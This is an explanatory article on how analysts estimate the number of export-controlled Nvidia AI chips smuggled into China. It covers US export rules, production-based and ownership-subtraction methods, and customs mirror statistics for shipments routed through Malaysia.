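# Estimating how many frontier AI chips could be smuggled into China in a year

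## What is being counted, and why can nobody simply count it?

AI chips are processors that carry out the parallel calculations behind large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones. Those that come up most often in this subject are the A100, released in 2020, the H100, H200 and H20 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 from its newer Blackwell generation. Since October 2022 the United States has banned the sale of the strongest chips to China without a licence. Some get there anyway, usually through a company in a third country that hides the real customer.

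Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China, so analysts infer the number from indirect evidence, and their ranges are wide. The working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024.

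### The rules since 2022

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that matched or beat the A100 on both computing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower interconnect, which it sold only in China (Grunewald and Aird, *AI chip smuggling into China*, 2023). In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the thresholds to cover the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to fit the new limits.

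China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips by April 2025, when the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on that chip as well, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The US lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules, loosened the policy further in January 2026. It had presumed that it would refuse any licence for a chip as strong as the H200. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. For example, an American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers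 have received. The change applies only to exports from the United States. The presumption of denial still covers an H200 that a broker in Singapore wants to send on to China, and Blackwell chips sent there from anywhere.

Licensed chips were slow to reach China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). Yet in mid-July the head of BIS told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China had its own import licensing system, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) dates the first Chinese approvals to August. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments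 despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping again by November, after selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in a single quarter.

BIS sees a risk of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so its newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send controlled chips there unless the buyer is American-owned. The rule also covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Congress may go further. In early December its leaders were adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and one would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

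Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends on when it entered China as well as on its model. For example, an H20 imported without a licence was legal in March 2025 but contraband in May. An A100 in a Chinese data centre is weak evidence of smuggling, since the owner may have bought it before the October 2022 controls. An H100 is much stronger evidence, because those controls were already in force when Nvidia launched it. An H200 used to be equally strong evidence, but since the licensed deliveries of 2026 an investigator needs the paperwork or serial number to tell whether it was smuggled.

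### What smuggling leaves out

Smuggling here means physically moving controlled chips into China in breach of US export rules. This breaks only American law. Selling the chips inside China is legal, as Epoch AI points out, so sellers there can advertise. Diversion happens earlier, when chips leave the lawful supply chain for a buyer who will send them to China. The number of chips diverted can differ from the number smuggled, since some diverted chips may never arrive.

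China has several sources of computing power besides smuggling, and a careless estimate can include them. The largest is lawful purchases: A100s from before the first controls, A800s and H800s from before October 2023, H20s, and now licensed H200s. If the Chinese buyer of a licensed chip passes it to a forbidden user, that is a violation and a real concern, but the chip was not smuggled into China.

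Huawei's Ascend chips are a separate category. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes some of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made others on orders that front companies placed for Huawei. Those orders were a serious evasion of US controls, but the chips they brought into China were Huawei's own design, and Grunewald and Fist count them separately from smuggled American chips.

The hardest boundary to keep in view is remote access, in which a Chinese customer rents chips that stay in a data centre abroad. Epoch AI's estimate excludes remote access, which US rules generally permitted when the estimate was made. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to roughly 760 H100s. Exporters have also needed a licence since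 November 2023 to sell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia, as the law blog CM Trade Law explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Breaking either rule is an export violation, but it adds to the number of smuggled chips only if the hardware moves to China.

The channels affect one another. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) suggest that firms that lose access to rented chips may try harder to get physical ones, by smuggling if necessary.

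### Chips, computing power and years

Estimates are given in either number of chips or H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure computing capacity in multiples of one H100, based on peak 8-bit operations per second. A B200 is worth about 2.5 H100e, an A100 about a third of one and an H20 roughly a sixth.

Estimates that agree on the number of chips smuggled can still differ in computing power if they assume different mixes of chips. For example, 100,000 chips amount to 100,000 H100e if all of them are H100s, but to 175,000 H100e, or 75% more, if half are B200s and the rest are H100s. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is about 30% above an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, when both count chips, and about 54% above it in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips were Blackwells.

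H100e is better than a plain count for measuring what the chips can do, but the plain count is better for measuring how much hardware got past customs. H100e is also a crude measure of capability. It leaves out memory, for instance, so an H200 scores the same as an H100 despite running many models faster.

Estimates also differ in the period they cover. Some measure the flow, which is the number of chips smuggled in one year, and others measure the stock, which is the total accumulated by a given date. The CNAS figure for 2024 is a flow, while Epoch AI's headline figure is a stock that covers everything through the end of 2025. Comparing the two makes smuggling look as if it has risen or fallen sharply, when the figures just cover different years. The stock can also keep growing while the flow falls, because chips from earlier years stay in use.

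### Why no register exists

In principle, a database could record each chip's owner and location. Grunewald and Aird recommended something similar in 2023, but no such database exists, and the parties who might hold this information mostly do not have it.

Even Nvidia, the obvious candidate to do the counting, often does not know where its chips are after they have been resold once or twice. It sells many of them to server manufacturers such as Supermicro, which build them into machines, often eight to a server, and sell those to distributors and cloud companies. Grunewald and Fist think the law encourages this ignorance. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so a company has reason to do the minimum of checking that keeps it out of legal trouble. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant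 to do so. Nvidia has written software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in, which may help a little with newer hardware. According to Tang and Tran, it appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips, and early versions of such technology locate a chip to within a few hundred miles.

BIS has little capacity to check in person. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers on the bureau's own staff as of May 2024. They estimate that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double the bureau's annual budget for export enforcement. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also reportedly limit what American investigators may do in China.

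Private researchers have sometimes traced smuggled chips when governments could not. After Russia invaded Ukraine, for example, they traced Western chips from weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had collected on the battlefield. In China, nobody has a comparable reason to open the machines containing the chips and publish the serial numbers, and anyone who tried would risk the attention of the security services.

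Even data on the legal trade is not normally public. We know the licence figures for 2026 only because a congressional chairman used a special legal power to publish them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed in the history of the governing statute. Those figures also record approvals, which turned out to be a poor guide to deliveries. If legal shipments are this hard to measure, a lack of detailed records on smuggling is weak evidence that few chips are smuggled.

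### Did, will and could

Without a count, analysts have to estimate, and they do not all estimate the same thing. Some estimate how many chips smugglers brought into China in a past year. Others forecast how many chips smugglers will bring in, which depends on prices, enforcement and changes in the rules. Zakaria's figure for 2025 is partly a forecast, since it projects from the CNAS number for 2024. A third question is how many chips smugglers could bring in if buyers with links to the Chinese state made a serious effort.

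Grunewald and Aird estimate actual and potential smuggling separately. For 2023, they expected actual smuggling in the hundreds of chips. For 2025, they gave a figure in the thousands if China-linked actors set out to smuggle on a large scale and the United States took no new measures against them. Quoting the 2025 figure as a prediction leaves out both conditions. They also reduced that figure to account for practical difficulty, partly from a general sense that such operations are harder than they look, so it is not a physical maximum either.

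The distinction also affects what could prove an estimate wrong. A 2025 count far above the upper end of the "could" estimate would have refuted it, but a low count would not have, because the buyers might not have tried.

Methods also differ in their starting point. A top-down estimate begins with a large total, such as world chip production or China's computing capacity, and assigns part of it to smuggling. A bottom-up estimate adds or multiplies small pieces, such as court cases, sellers or front companies, to reach a total. Authors do not use these labels consistently, so it is safer to look at which number the analyst started from. For example, multiplying the number of gray-market sellers by their average sales looks bottom-up because it starts from individual sellers, but some would call it top-down because it sizes a whole market without listing any transactions.

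### Reading the ranges

Most of these estimates come with a 90% or 95% interval. Nobody has sampled smuggled chips, so these intervals express judgement, unlike those in an opinion poll, which reflect chance in who was sampled. Grunewald and Aird define theirs as a range in which they are confident the true value lies, given their assumptions. If an analyst has good judgement, the truth should fall outside their 90% intervals about one time in ten and outside their 95% intervals about one time in twenty.

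The same belief looks vaguer when stated as a 95% interval than as a 90% interval, and by more than one might expect. Analysts often describe these quantities with a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It suits numbers that may be several times larger or smaller than the best guess. If the top of the 90% interval on such a curve is 40 times its bottom, the top of the 95% interval is about 80 times its bottom.

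Most analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to turn uncertain inputs into an uncertain total. In an invented example, an analyst is 90% sure that China has between 30 and 300 sellers of smuggled chips, and 90% sure that the average seller moves between 300 and 3,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range of 9,000 to 900,000 chips. That is too wide for a 90% range, because the two guesses are unlikely to both be badly off in the same direction. So a computer draws a number of sellers at random from the first range and a sales figure from the second, multiplies them, records the result and repeats this many thousands of times. If both inputs are lognormal and independent, the middle result is about 90,000, and 90% of the results fall between roughly 18,000 and 460,000.

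The average of those results, about 147,000, is much higher than the median because the few draws in which both inputs are large pull it up. The same skew explains why, in the published tables, Epoch AI's medians for 2024 and 2025 sum to 449,000 chips but its median for the two years together is 466,000. The medians of skewed quantities generally do not sum to the median of their total.

The simulation does arithmetic on guesses and adds no new evidence. If the true number of sellers is 1,000, all of the thousands of runs started from a bad guess, but the interval will look just as credible.

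## What does total chip production say about the number that could be smuggled?

Smugglers cannot move more chips than manufacturers make, and output is much easier to estimate than smuggling because Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter. An analyst can estimate smuggling by multiplying output by the share assumed to leak into China, or can subtract every chip with a known owner from output and treat the remainder as possibly smuggled.

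### Estimating output from revenue

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It splits Nvidia's reported revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using executives' comments on quarterly results, and divides each part by an estimated average price. For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell chips in the quarter ending January 2025. At roughly $37,000 each, that is about 300,000 chips.

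Price is the least certain input. Reported prices for an H100 in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000, and some may include part of the cost of the server. Nvidia's reported revenue also includes some software and server parts, so dividing all of it by the price of a bare chip would overestimate the number of chips. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, although Epoch AI is more confident in its figures for Nvidia than for any other company.

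These estimates have had one good check. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. The revenue model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is close for an estimate pieced together from public reports. But its Blackwell figure is 460,000 below Huang's, and that gap is about as large as the number of chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025 combined.

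### Multiplying output by a leakage share

Grunewald and Aird knew of only one earlier estimate of AI chip smuggling when they wrote their 2023 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Fiona Pollack had made it that April, in an unpublished manuscript. According to the report, Pollack estimated how many A100s Nvidia made in a year and then what percentage of them might be diverted to China. Pollack's estimate was about 50 chips a year, with a 95% interval from 0 to 40,000.

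The median is so low because Pollack thought there was a substantial chance of little or no smuggling. Grunewald and Aird could reproduce the figures by putting a 20% probability on zero and spreading the other 80% over a lognormal distribution. Then Reuters reported that banned Nvidia chips were on sale in China, which ruled out zero. Grunewald and Aird therefore raised the bottom of the interval to 10 chips, left the top at 40,000 and gave a new median of 2,000.

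That median looks like a mistake, because a lognormal curve with a 95% interval from 10 to 40,000 has a median of about 630. The report's 4% chance of more than 25,000 chips does fit such a curve. Whether the right figure is 630 or 2,000, the central estimate rose more than tenfold. Nobody had learned anything new about production, but a single news investigation had changed what share of it seemed reasonable.

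Leakage shares are also easy to misread because they depend on which production figure is the denominator. Pollack put A100 production at about 1.5 million a year, so 50 smuggled chips would be one in 30,000, and the upper bound of 40,000 would be 2.7%. The IAPS report lists the same 40,000 chips as 0.8% because it divides by the 5 million advanced chips it assumed Nvidia would make in 2025.

Grunewald and Aird reached 5 million by projecting forward from Pollack's A100 figure, a press report that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s in 2023, and Nvidia's plan to triple H100 production in 2024. They used this total only to give a sense of scale. Their upper bound for what smugglers could bring into China in 2025 was about 200,000 chips, or 4% of the total. They estimated that bound independently of the production figure, chiefly by imagining routes that smugglers might use.

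The 2023 guess of 5 million chips a year was roughly right. Subtracting the roughly 300,000 Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped by January 2025 from Huang's 3 million leaves 2.7 million for February to October. Based on the revenue and prices that Epoch AI collected, Nvidia also sold perhaps half a million H100s and H200s combined and 400,000 H20s in those nine months. That makes 3.6 million chips, or 4.8 million over a full year at the same pace. Using Epoch AI's lower count of Blackwells, the yearly figure would be about 4.2 million.

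Grunewald and Aird's guess about smuggling was probably less accurate than their forecast of output. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, which is about 6% of 4.8 million and well above their upper bound. If that estimate is correct, Grunewald and Aird forecast output to within about 20% but set the bound on smuggling too low, because nearly all the uncertainty was in the share of chips smuggled.

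Better research on Nvidia's sales would hardly narrow the estimate of smuggled chips, because the leakage share is much more uncertain than total output. Suppose an analyst's 90% interval for output spans a factor of two, and the interval for the leakage share spans a factor of 40, from 0.25% to 10%. If both are lognormal and independent, the interval for the number of smuggled chips spans a factor of about 43. Learning the exact output would narrow that only to 40.

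Inspectors could measure the share by picking exported chips at random and asking the owners to produce them. In a calculation that Grunewald and Aird credit to Tim Fist, the sample is about 4,600 chips out of 10 million. If the owners produced every chip in the sample, it would be very unlikely that as many as 10,000 of the 10 million had gone missing. But to draw the sample, inspectors would need a register of the chips and their owners, and none exists. Without one, an analyst has to take the share from other sources, usually evidence about smuggling, and multiplying it by output then only restates that evidence.

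### Subtracting the chips with known owners

The subtraction method doesn't require guessing what share of chips is smuggled. If analysts could find the lawful owner of nearly every chip, the few left over would be the suspicious ones. Epoch AI has published detailed estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, and its method shows how close analysts can get to that.

Epoch AI starts with the largest buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, using estimates by financial analysts and research firms, and compares the results with what each company says it spent on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the portion of Meta's total spending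 that went to Nvidia would have fallen, which seemed wrong for a company investing so heavily in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%.

Some owners disclose more about their chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI used these figures to work out how much power each newly added chip needed. It adjusted for newer chip models, converted the 850 megawatts that CoreWeave had a year later into chips, and added those probably waiting for installation. The result was about 852,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 811,000 to 866,000.

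The listed owners hold roughly three quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's figures put the total at about 15 million H100e, so the remaining quarter is nearly 4 million, about six times Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. Most of this remainder surely belongs to lawful owners that are too small or too private to list. Epoch AI names dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories, but it has no full breakdown.

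More research could shrink the number of chips unaccounted for, but the chips left over would not necessarily be the smuggled ones. A smuggled chip usually has a lawful owner on paper, because someone had to buy it before sending it to China. If analysts could trace every invoice, the remainder would be zero however much smuggling there was. For example, an analyst who found an invoice for 10,000 chips bought by a Malaysian cloud company would subtract all 10,000, even if half of them were now in Shenzhen. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly has far fewer chips in its data centres than it bought, but it would have looked like an ordinary owner until someone compared the two numbers.

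To avoid this, they would have to subtract only the chips they can trace to a particular building outside China, which is much harder. Epoch AI also tracks the locations of large AI data centres, but the ones it has found hold a minority of the world's AI chips.

Since 30 April 2026, according to Epoch AI's changelog, the ownership data has included a separate entry for chips smuggled into China. The number comes from Epoch AI's study of court cases, press investigations and Chinese sellers, not from the subtraction, so it does not independently support that study.

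### How errors swamp the remainder

The world's stock of AI chips was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. A 10% error in that figure would be 2 million H100e, about three times Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled, 660,000 H100e.

If analysts had traced lawful owners for exactly 19.34 million H100e, a world stock of 20 million would leave 660,000 unexplained. A stock of 22 million would leave 2.66 million, about four times as many, and a stock of 18 million would leave minus 1.34 million, which is impossible.

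The errors partly cancel because Epoch AI estimates the holdings of most large owners as shares of Nvidia's sales. If it has put those sales 10% too high, it has put those holdings about 10% too high as well, and the remainder is off by a similar proportion. But the remainder still depends on how accurate the shares are. The adjustment to Meta's share was a sensible judgement, but two percentage points of Nvidia's sales in 2025 is well over 100,000 H100e. If several such judgements erred in the same direction, they could make the remainder too large or too small by as many chips as smugglers move in a year.

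Ordinary data errors can also distort the result of the subtraction method. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its ownership data because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category and so had counted them twice. The error had added about 1 million H100e, or around 5%, to the world total. Before the correction, the subtraction method would have overstated the number of chips without a known owner by the same amount, which is 1.5 times the central estimate of all smuggling.

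The double count was hard to spot from the headline numbers. Epoch AI first reported that the five largest owners held about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A later version of its analysis gives 71%, and removing the double count would account for most of the difference. Both figures show that a few companies dominate AI computing, but the gap between them is larger than the quantity of smuggled chips being estimated.

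Even if the counts of chips sold and chips installed were exact, the gap between them would include chips that had not been smuggled. Nvidia counts a chip as sold when it delivers it to its immediate customer, often a company that builds servers. The final owner may not receive the chip until weeks later, and may need weeks or months more to install it. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, which was 7% to 8% of Nvidia's sales. That implies total sales of around 700,000 H100e a month, so a one-month delay between sale and installation would create a gap about as large as two years of smuggling. Chips that have broken down or gone out of service would also be missing from data centres, and Epoch AI makes no general allowance for them.

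Better disclosure probably wouldn't fix this. CoreWeave's holdings are about as well documented as any owner's, and the interval for them still runs about 3% either side of the middle. A 3% error in the world stock would be 600,000 H100e. Errors for different owners would partly offset each other if they were unrelated, but many of the estimates rest on the same assumptions about Nvidia's prices and mix of chips.

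### What output can rule out

Production limits how many chips could be smuggled, but the limit is lower than total production because some AI chips are not for sale. Until 2026, Google kept all the chips it designed, called TPUs, and rented out time on them. Amazon has done the same with its Trainium chips. Meta and Microsoft also have their own chips, but so few that Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals. Grunewald and Aird left TPUs out of their scenarios because a smuggler cannot use a front company to order chips that nobody sells.

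According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and around three-quarters of that is in TPUs. TPUs therefore make up nearly a fifth of the total. Google has been the only owner of TPUs, but that is changing. Anthropic, an American AI developer, ordered $21 billion worth in late 2025 and early 2026 from Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. If more outside buyers follow, TPUs should be counted among the chips that smugglers could obtain.

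Smuggled chips make up a larger share of the total when it excludes chips that smugglers cannot easily reach. The central estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world stock, more than 4% of Nvidia's chips, and more than a sixth of the Nvidia chips not held by the big known owners. The last comparison is probably the most informative, because Epoch AI finds that most smuggled chips seem to pass through server builders or smaller Asian cloud companies, and it assumes that none came from the holdings of the largest American buyers.

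It also gives a rough test of the highest estimates. The top of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling, 1.6 million H100e, would take up over 40% of those leftover chips. The leftover chips also have to supply smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects, and Nvidia says the government-backed projects brought in about 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025. A figure of 3 million would leave these buyers with very little, so it could be true only if many of them were fronts for Chinese customers or if the big companies owned much less than analysts think. Sales data can't rule out either possibility, but anyone who proposes such a figure should argue for one of them.

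Epoch AI used its ownership totals in a similar way when it first published them. Chinese companies owned millions fewer chips than the largest American owners, and Epoch judged that smuggling was unlikely to close the gap. That conclusion holds even if its estimate of smuggling is off by a factor of two.

The test works best for a specific chip at a specific time, especially soon after launch, when few exist. Nvidia had shipped only about 300,000 Blackwells by January 2025, so a claim that 200,000 were already in China would mean that smugglers had obtained two-thirds of the world's supply while the richest technology companies were waiting for chips. Analysts can also check the output figure against the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* converts numbers of chips into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed to make them. An output estimate that requires more of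 these than suppliers produced must be wrong.

Total chip production becomes a less useful ceiling on smuggling as it grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI. Smugglers could double the computing power they bring into China every year and still take a shrinking share of the total, so a stable or falling share would be weak evidence that enforcement was working.

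Sales data sets no lower limit on the number of chips smuggled. A smuggler's front company pays for its chips like any other customer, so Nvidia's accounts would look the same whether 10,000 or 500,000 of its chips had gone on to China.

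## What can customs records reveal?

Customs records show where Nvidia's hardware went, while the company's accounts show who paid for it. People sometimes confuse the two, most often over Singapore. Many companies run their purchasing from there and have the machines delivered elsewhere. In Nvidia's financial year ending January 2025, customers with Singapore billing addresses accounted for 18% of its revenue, which looks suspicious for so small a country, but only about 2% of revenue came from goods shipped there.

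Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion, so the gap between the two percentages is worth about $21 billion. If someone counted all of this as missing AI hardware, at about $31,000 per chip, they would get some 670,000 missing chips, well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled by every route in 2024 and 2025.

The low shipping figure also does not rule out smuggling by Singaporean companies. A firm can place an order in Singapore, have the servers delivered to Malaysia and then send them on to China. Singapore's customs service would have no record of them.

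### Comparing two countries' books

Two customs services normally record the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. Mirror statistics compare the two records.

An analyst first picks a product, a pair of countries and a period. Most countries use the same basic system of product codes, so the analyst can compare, for example, how much of the product Malaysia recorded as exports to China with how much China recorded as imports from Malaysia. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries leave them out, so the analyst adjusts for that before subtracting one total from the other. Some difference is normal, so the analyst judges whether a gap is unusual by comparing it with the gaps for similar products, other trading partners or earlier years.

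Smuggling creates a gap between two countries' customs records when traders have a reason to mislead one customs service but not the other. A company sending H100s from Malaysia to China wants to avoid American investigators. Since 14 July 2025 it has also needed a Malaysian permit and has had to give at least 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). The buyer breaks no Chinese law by importing an H100, so it has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs.

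*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is in the direction one would expect if exporters were hiding shipments and importers were not. Juniewicz describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, not as proof of it.

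Malaysia received enough hardware to supply that much. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reports that Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's high-end chips, exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. Those 15 months of imports come to more than twice the gap. But imports into Malaysia are poor evidence of smuggling on their own, because the country has many new data centres. Some may rent their chips to Chinese customers, which is remote access rather than smuggling.

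### Turning the gap into chips

Customs figures are in dollars, so an analyst needs a price per chip to convert them into chips. In the largest American case, against employees of Supermicro, Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about $31,000 per chip. This price includes each chip's share of the rest of the server, as it should, because customs services value the whole machine. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips.

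Chinese purchase contracts give a similar price. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026 (C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026)). That is about $30,000 each.

Other cases suggest different prices. One involved about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, or $25,000 each. In mid-2025, sellers inside China sold an estimated 24,000 chips for $1 billion, or nearly $42,000 each, partly because resellers add a margin. The gap would represent fewer chips if a Chinese importer declared the resale price, and more if it understated the value to save tax.

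Some of the missing $3.2 billion may also be servers without any controlled chips. They could be ordinary web servers, or machines with H20s that China imported before the United States restricted that chip in April 2025. The number of controlled chips falls in proportion to their share of the value:

| Price per controlled chip | No other servers | 25% other servers | 50% other servers | 75% other servers |
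|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 128,000 | 96,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| $31,000 | 103,000 | 77,000 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| $42,000 | 76,000 | 57,000 | 38,000 | 19,000 |

The estimate varies by a factor of about 1.7 depending on the price used, and by a factor of four depending on the share of other servers. Knowing what was in the machines would therefore help more than better price data. Exporters of ordinary servers have little reason to hide them, so controlled chips probably make up a larger share of the gap than of the server trade as a whole. But this reasoning holds only if concealment caused the gap.

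If the mix of chips was the same as in the Supermicro case, the gap would come to around 180,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power. If the chips were all H100s at $25,000 each, the gap would be 128,000 chips, which is more chips than with the Supermicro mix but less computing power.

A figure of 100,000 chips would be a little over a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate for the two years, which is plausible for a single route. Adding it to the chips known from court cases and press investigations could double-count any that passed through Malaysia.

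### Innocent reasons for a gap

Freight and insurance explain very little of the gap. Servers are expensive for their weight, and even if shipping added 10% to their value, Malaysia's $0.6 billion of exports would become only $0.66 billion of Chinese imports. A markup could matter more. Epoch AI thinks that smuggled chips may resell for up to about twice the manufacturer's price. If the Malaysian exporters declared the lower price and the Chinese importers declared double, the same goods would account for $1.2 billion of China's imports, still leaving $2.6 billion unexplained.

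Timing is an even smaller problem over two years. Goods that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would appear only in China's total for the period. But China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a typical month's goods in transit would explain only 5% of the gap. Goods that left in December 2025 and arrived the next month would offset some of that.

Re-exports could explain much more of the gap between import and export records. Importing countries usually record where a product was made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. Suppose a factory in Malaysia builds a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a Chinese company. Malaysia would record an export to Singapore, and China would record an import from Malaysia. Both records would be correct, but China would have recorded one more server from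 Malaysia than Malaysia recorded sending to China.

The same convention can also hide smuggling. If a factory in Taiwan builds a server and a smuggler sends it to China through Malaysia, an accurate Chinese import form would list Taiwan as the origin, so the server would not add to the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records.

Goods that only pass through a country cause a similar problem, because export statistics often leave them out. A server that spends two days in a Malaysian free trade zone may never appear in Malaysia's export statistics, even if everyone declares it truthfully.

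Hong Kong complicates the comparison further because it keeps its own trade statistics. If Malaysian companies sent servers to Hong Kong and traders there sent them on to the mainland, Malaysia's exports to mainland China would look too low. An analyst can check for this by also counting Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong. Even if that closed the gap, it would not show that the trade was legal, because the American chip controls cover Hong Kong too.

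Not all chips that reach Hong Kong stay in China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it gets them from Malaysia. These are sales claims, so they do not show how many chips were shipped along this route.

Misclassification is the other explanation large enough to matter. Computer systems of every kind, from cheap laptops to servers full of Nvidia chips, share the product heading 8471, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out. Countries divide the heading into narrower codes, but an exporter and an importer can honestly choose different ones. For example, one might call a partly built server a computer and the other computer parts. Analysts can test for this by repeating the comparison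 with a broader group of products. If most of the gap disappears, the two countries probably put the same goods in different categories.

That test cannot distinguish an honest mistake from a lie, since a smuggler who labels servers as parts produces the same pattern. Monthly figures might help, because the gap should have widened after July 2025 if exporters were avoiding the Malaysian permit. A large gap before then would need another cause, such as fear of American investigators or ordinary re-exports.

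Freight costs and timing differences are therefore too small to explain the $3.2 billion gap, but re-exports and misclassification could explain much of it. The gap is a good reason to investigate the route, though the amount smuggled could have been less than $3.2 billion.

### When false labels fool both sides

The true amount could also be higher than the gap suggests, because smugglers can declare servers as other goods. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers, worth about $12.2 million and declared as electric components, in the free trade zone of the country's main airport (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). In June, officers at the same airport had seized 72 servers declared as computer components (OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026)). Malaysian officials believe one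 syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including these two. They said only that the servers were going to another Asian country.

The effect of a false label on mirror statistics depends on how long the smuggler keeps it. Suppose a smuggler declares $10 million of servers as electric components in Malaysia, and the buyer declares them correctly in China. China will then record $10 million more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records in server exports to China, and $10 million less in components. In principle an analyst could match the two gaps, but Malaysia sells so many electronic components to China that the gap in components would be hard to notice.

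If the buyer uses the false label in China too, both countries will record $10 million of components and the gap will disappear. The comparison will also miss undeclared chips in a traveller's suitcase, because neither country has a record of them. So mirror statistics can only detect smuggling when the two countries' records differ. A smuggling network that controls both the exporter and the importer can easily make their declarations match, so a shrinking gap could mean either less smuggling or better coordination.

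The seizures also show that chip counts based on dollar values can be misleading. The servers seized in October were worth about $407,000 each, while those seized in June were worth about $181,000. If each server held eight AI chips, a common number, that would be about $51,000 per chip in October and $23,000 in June.

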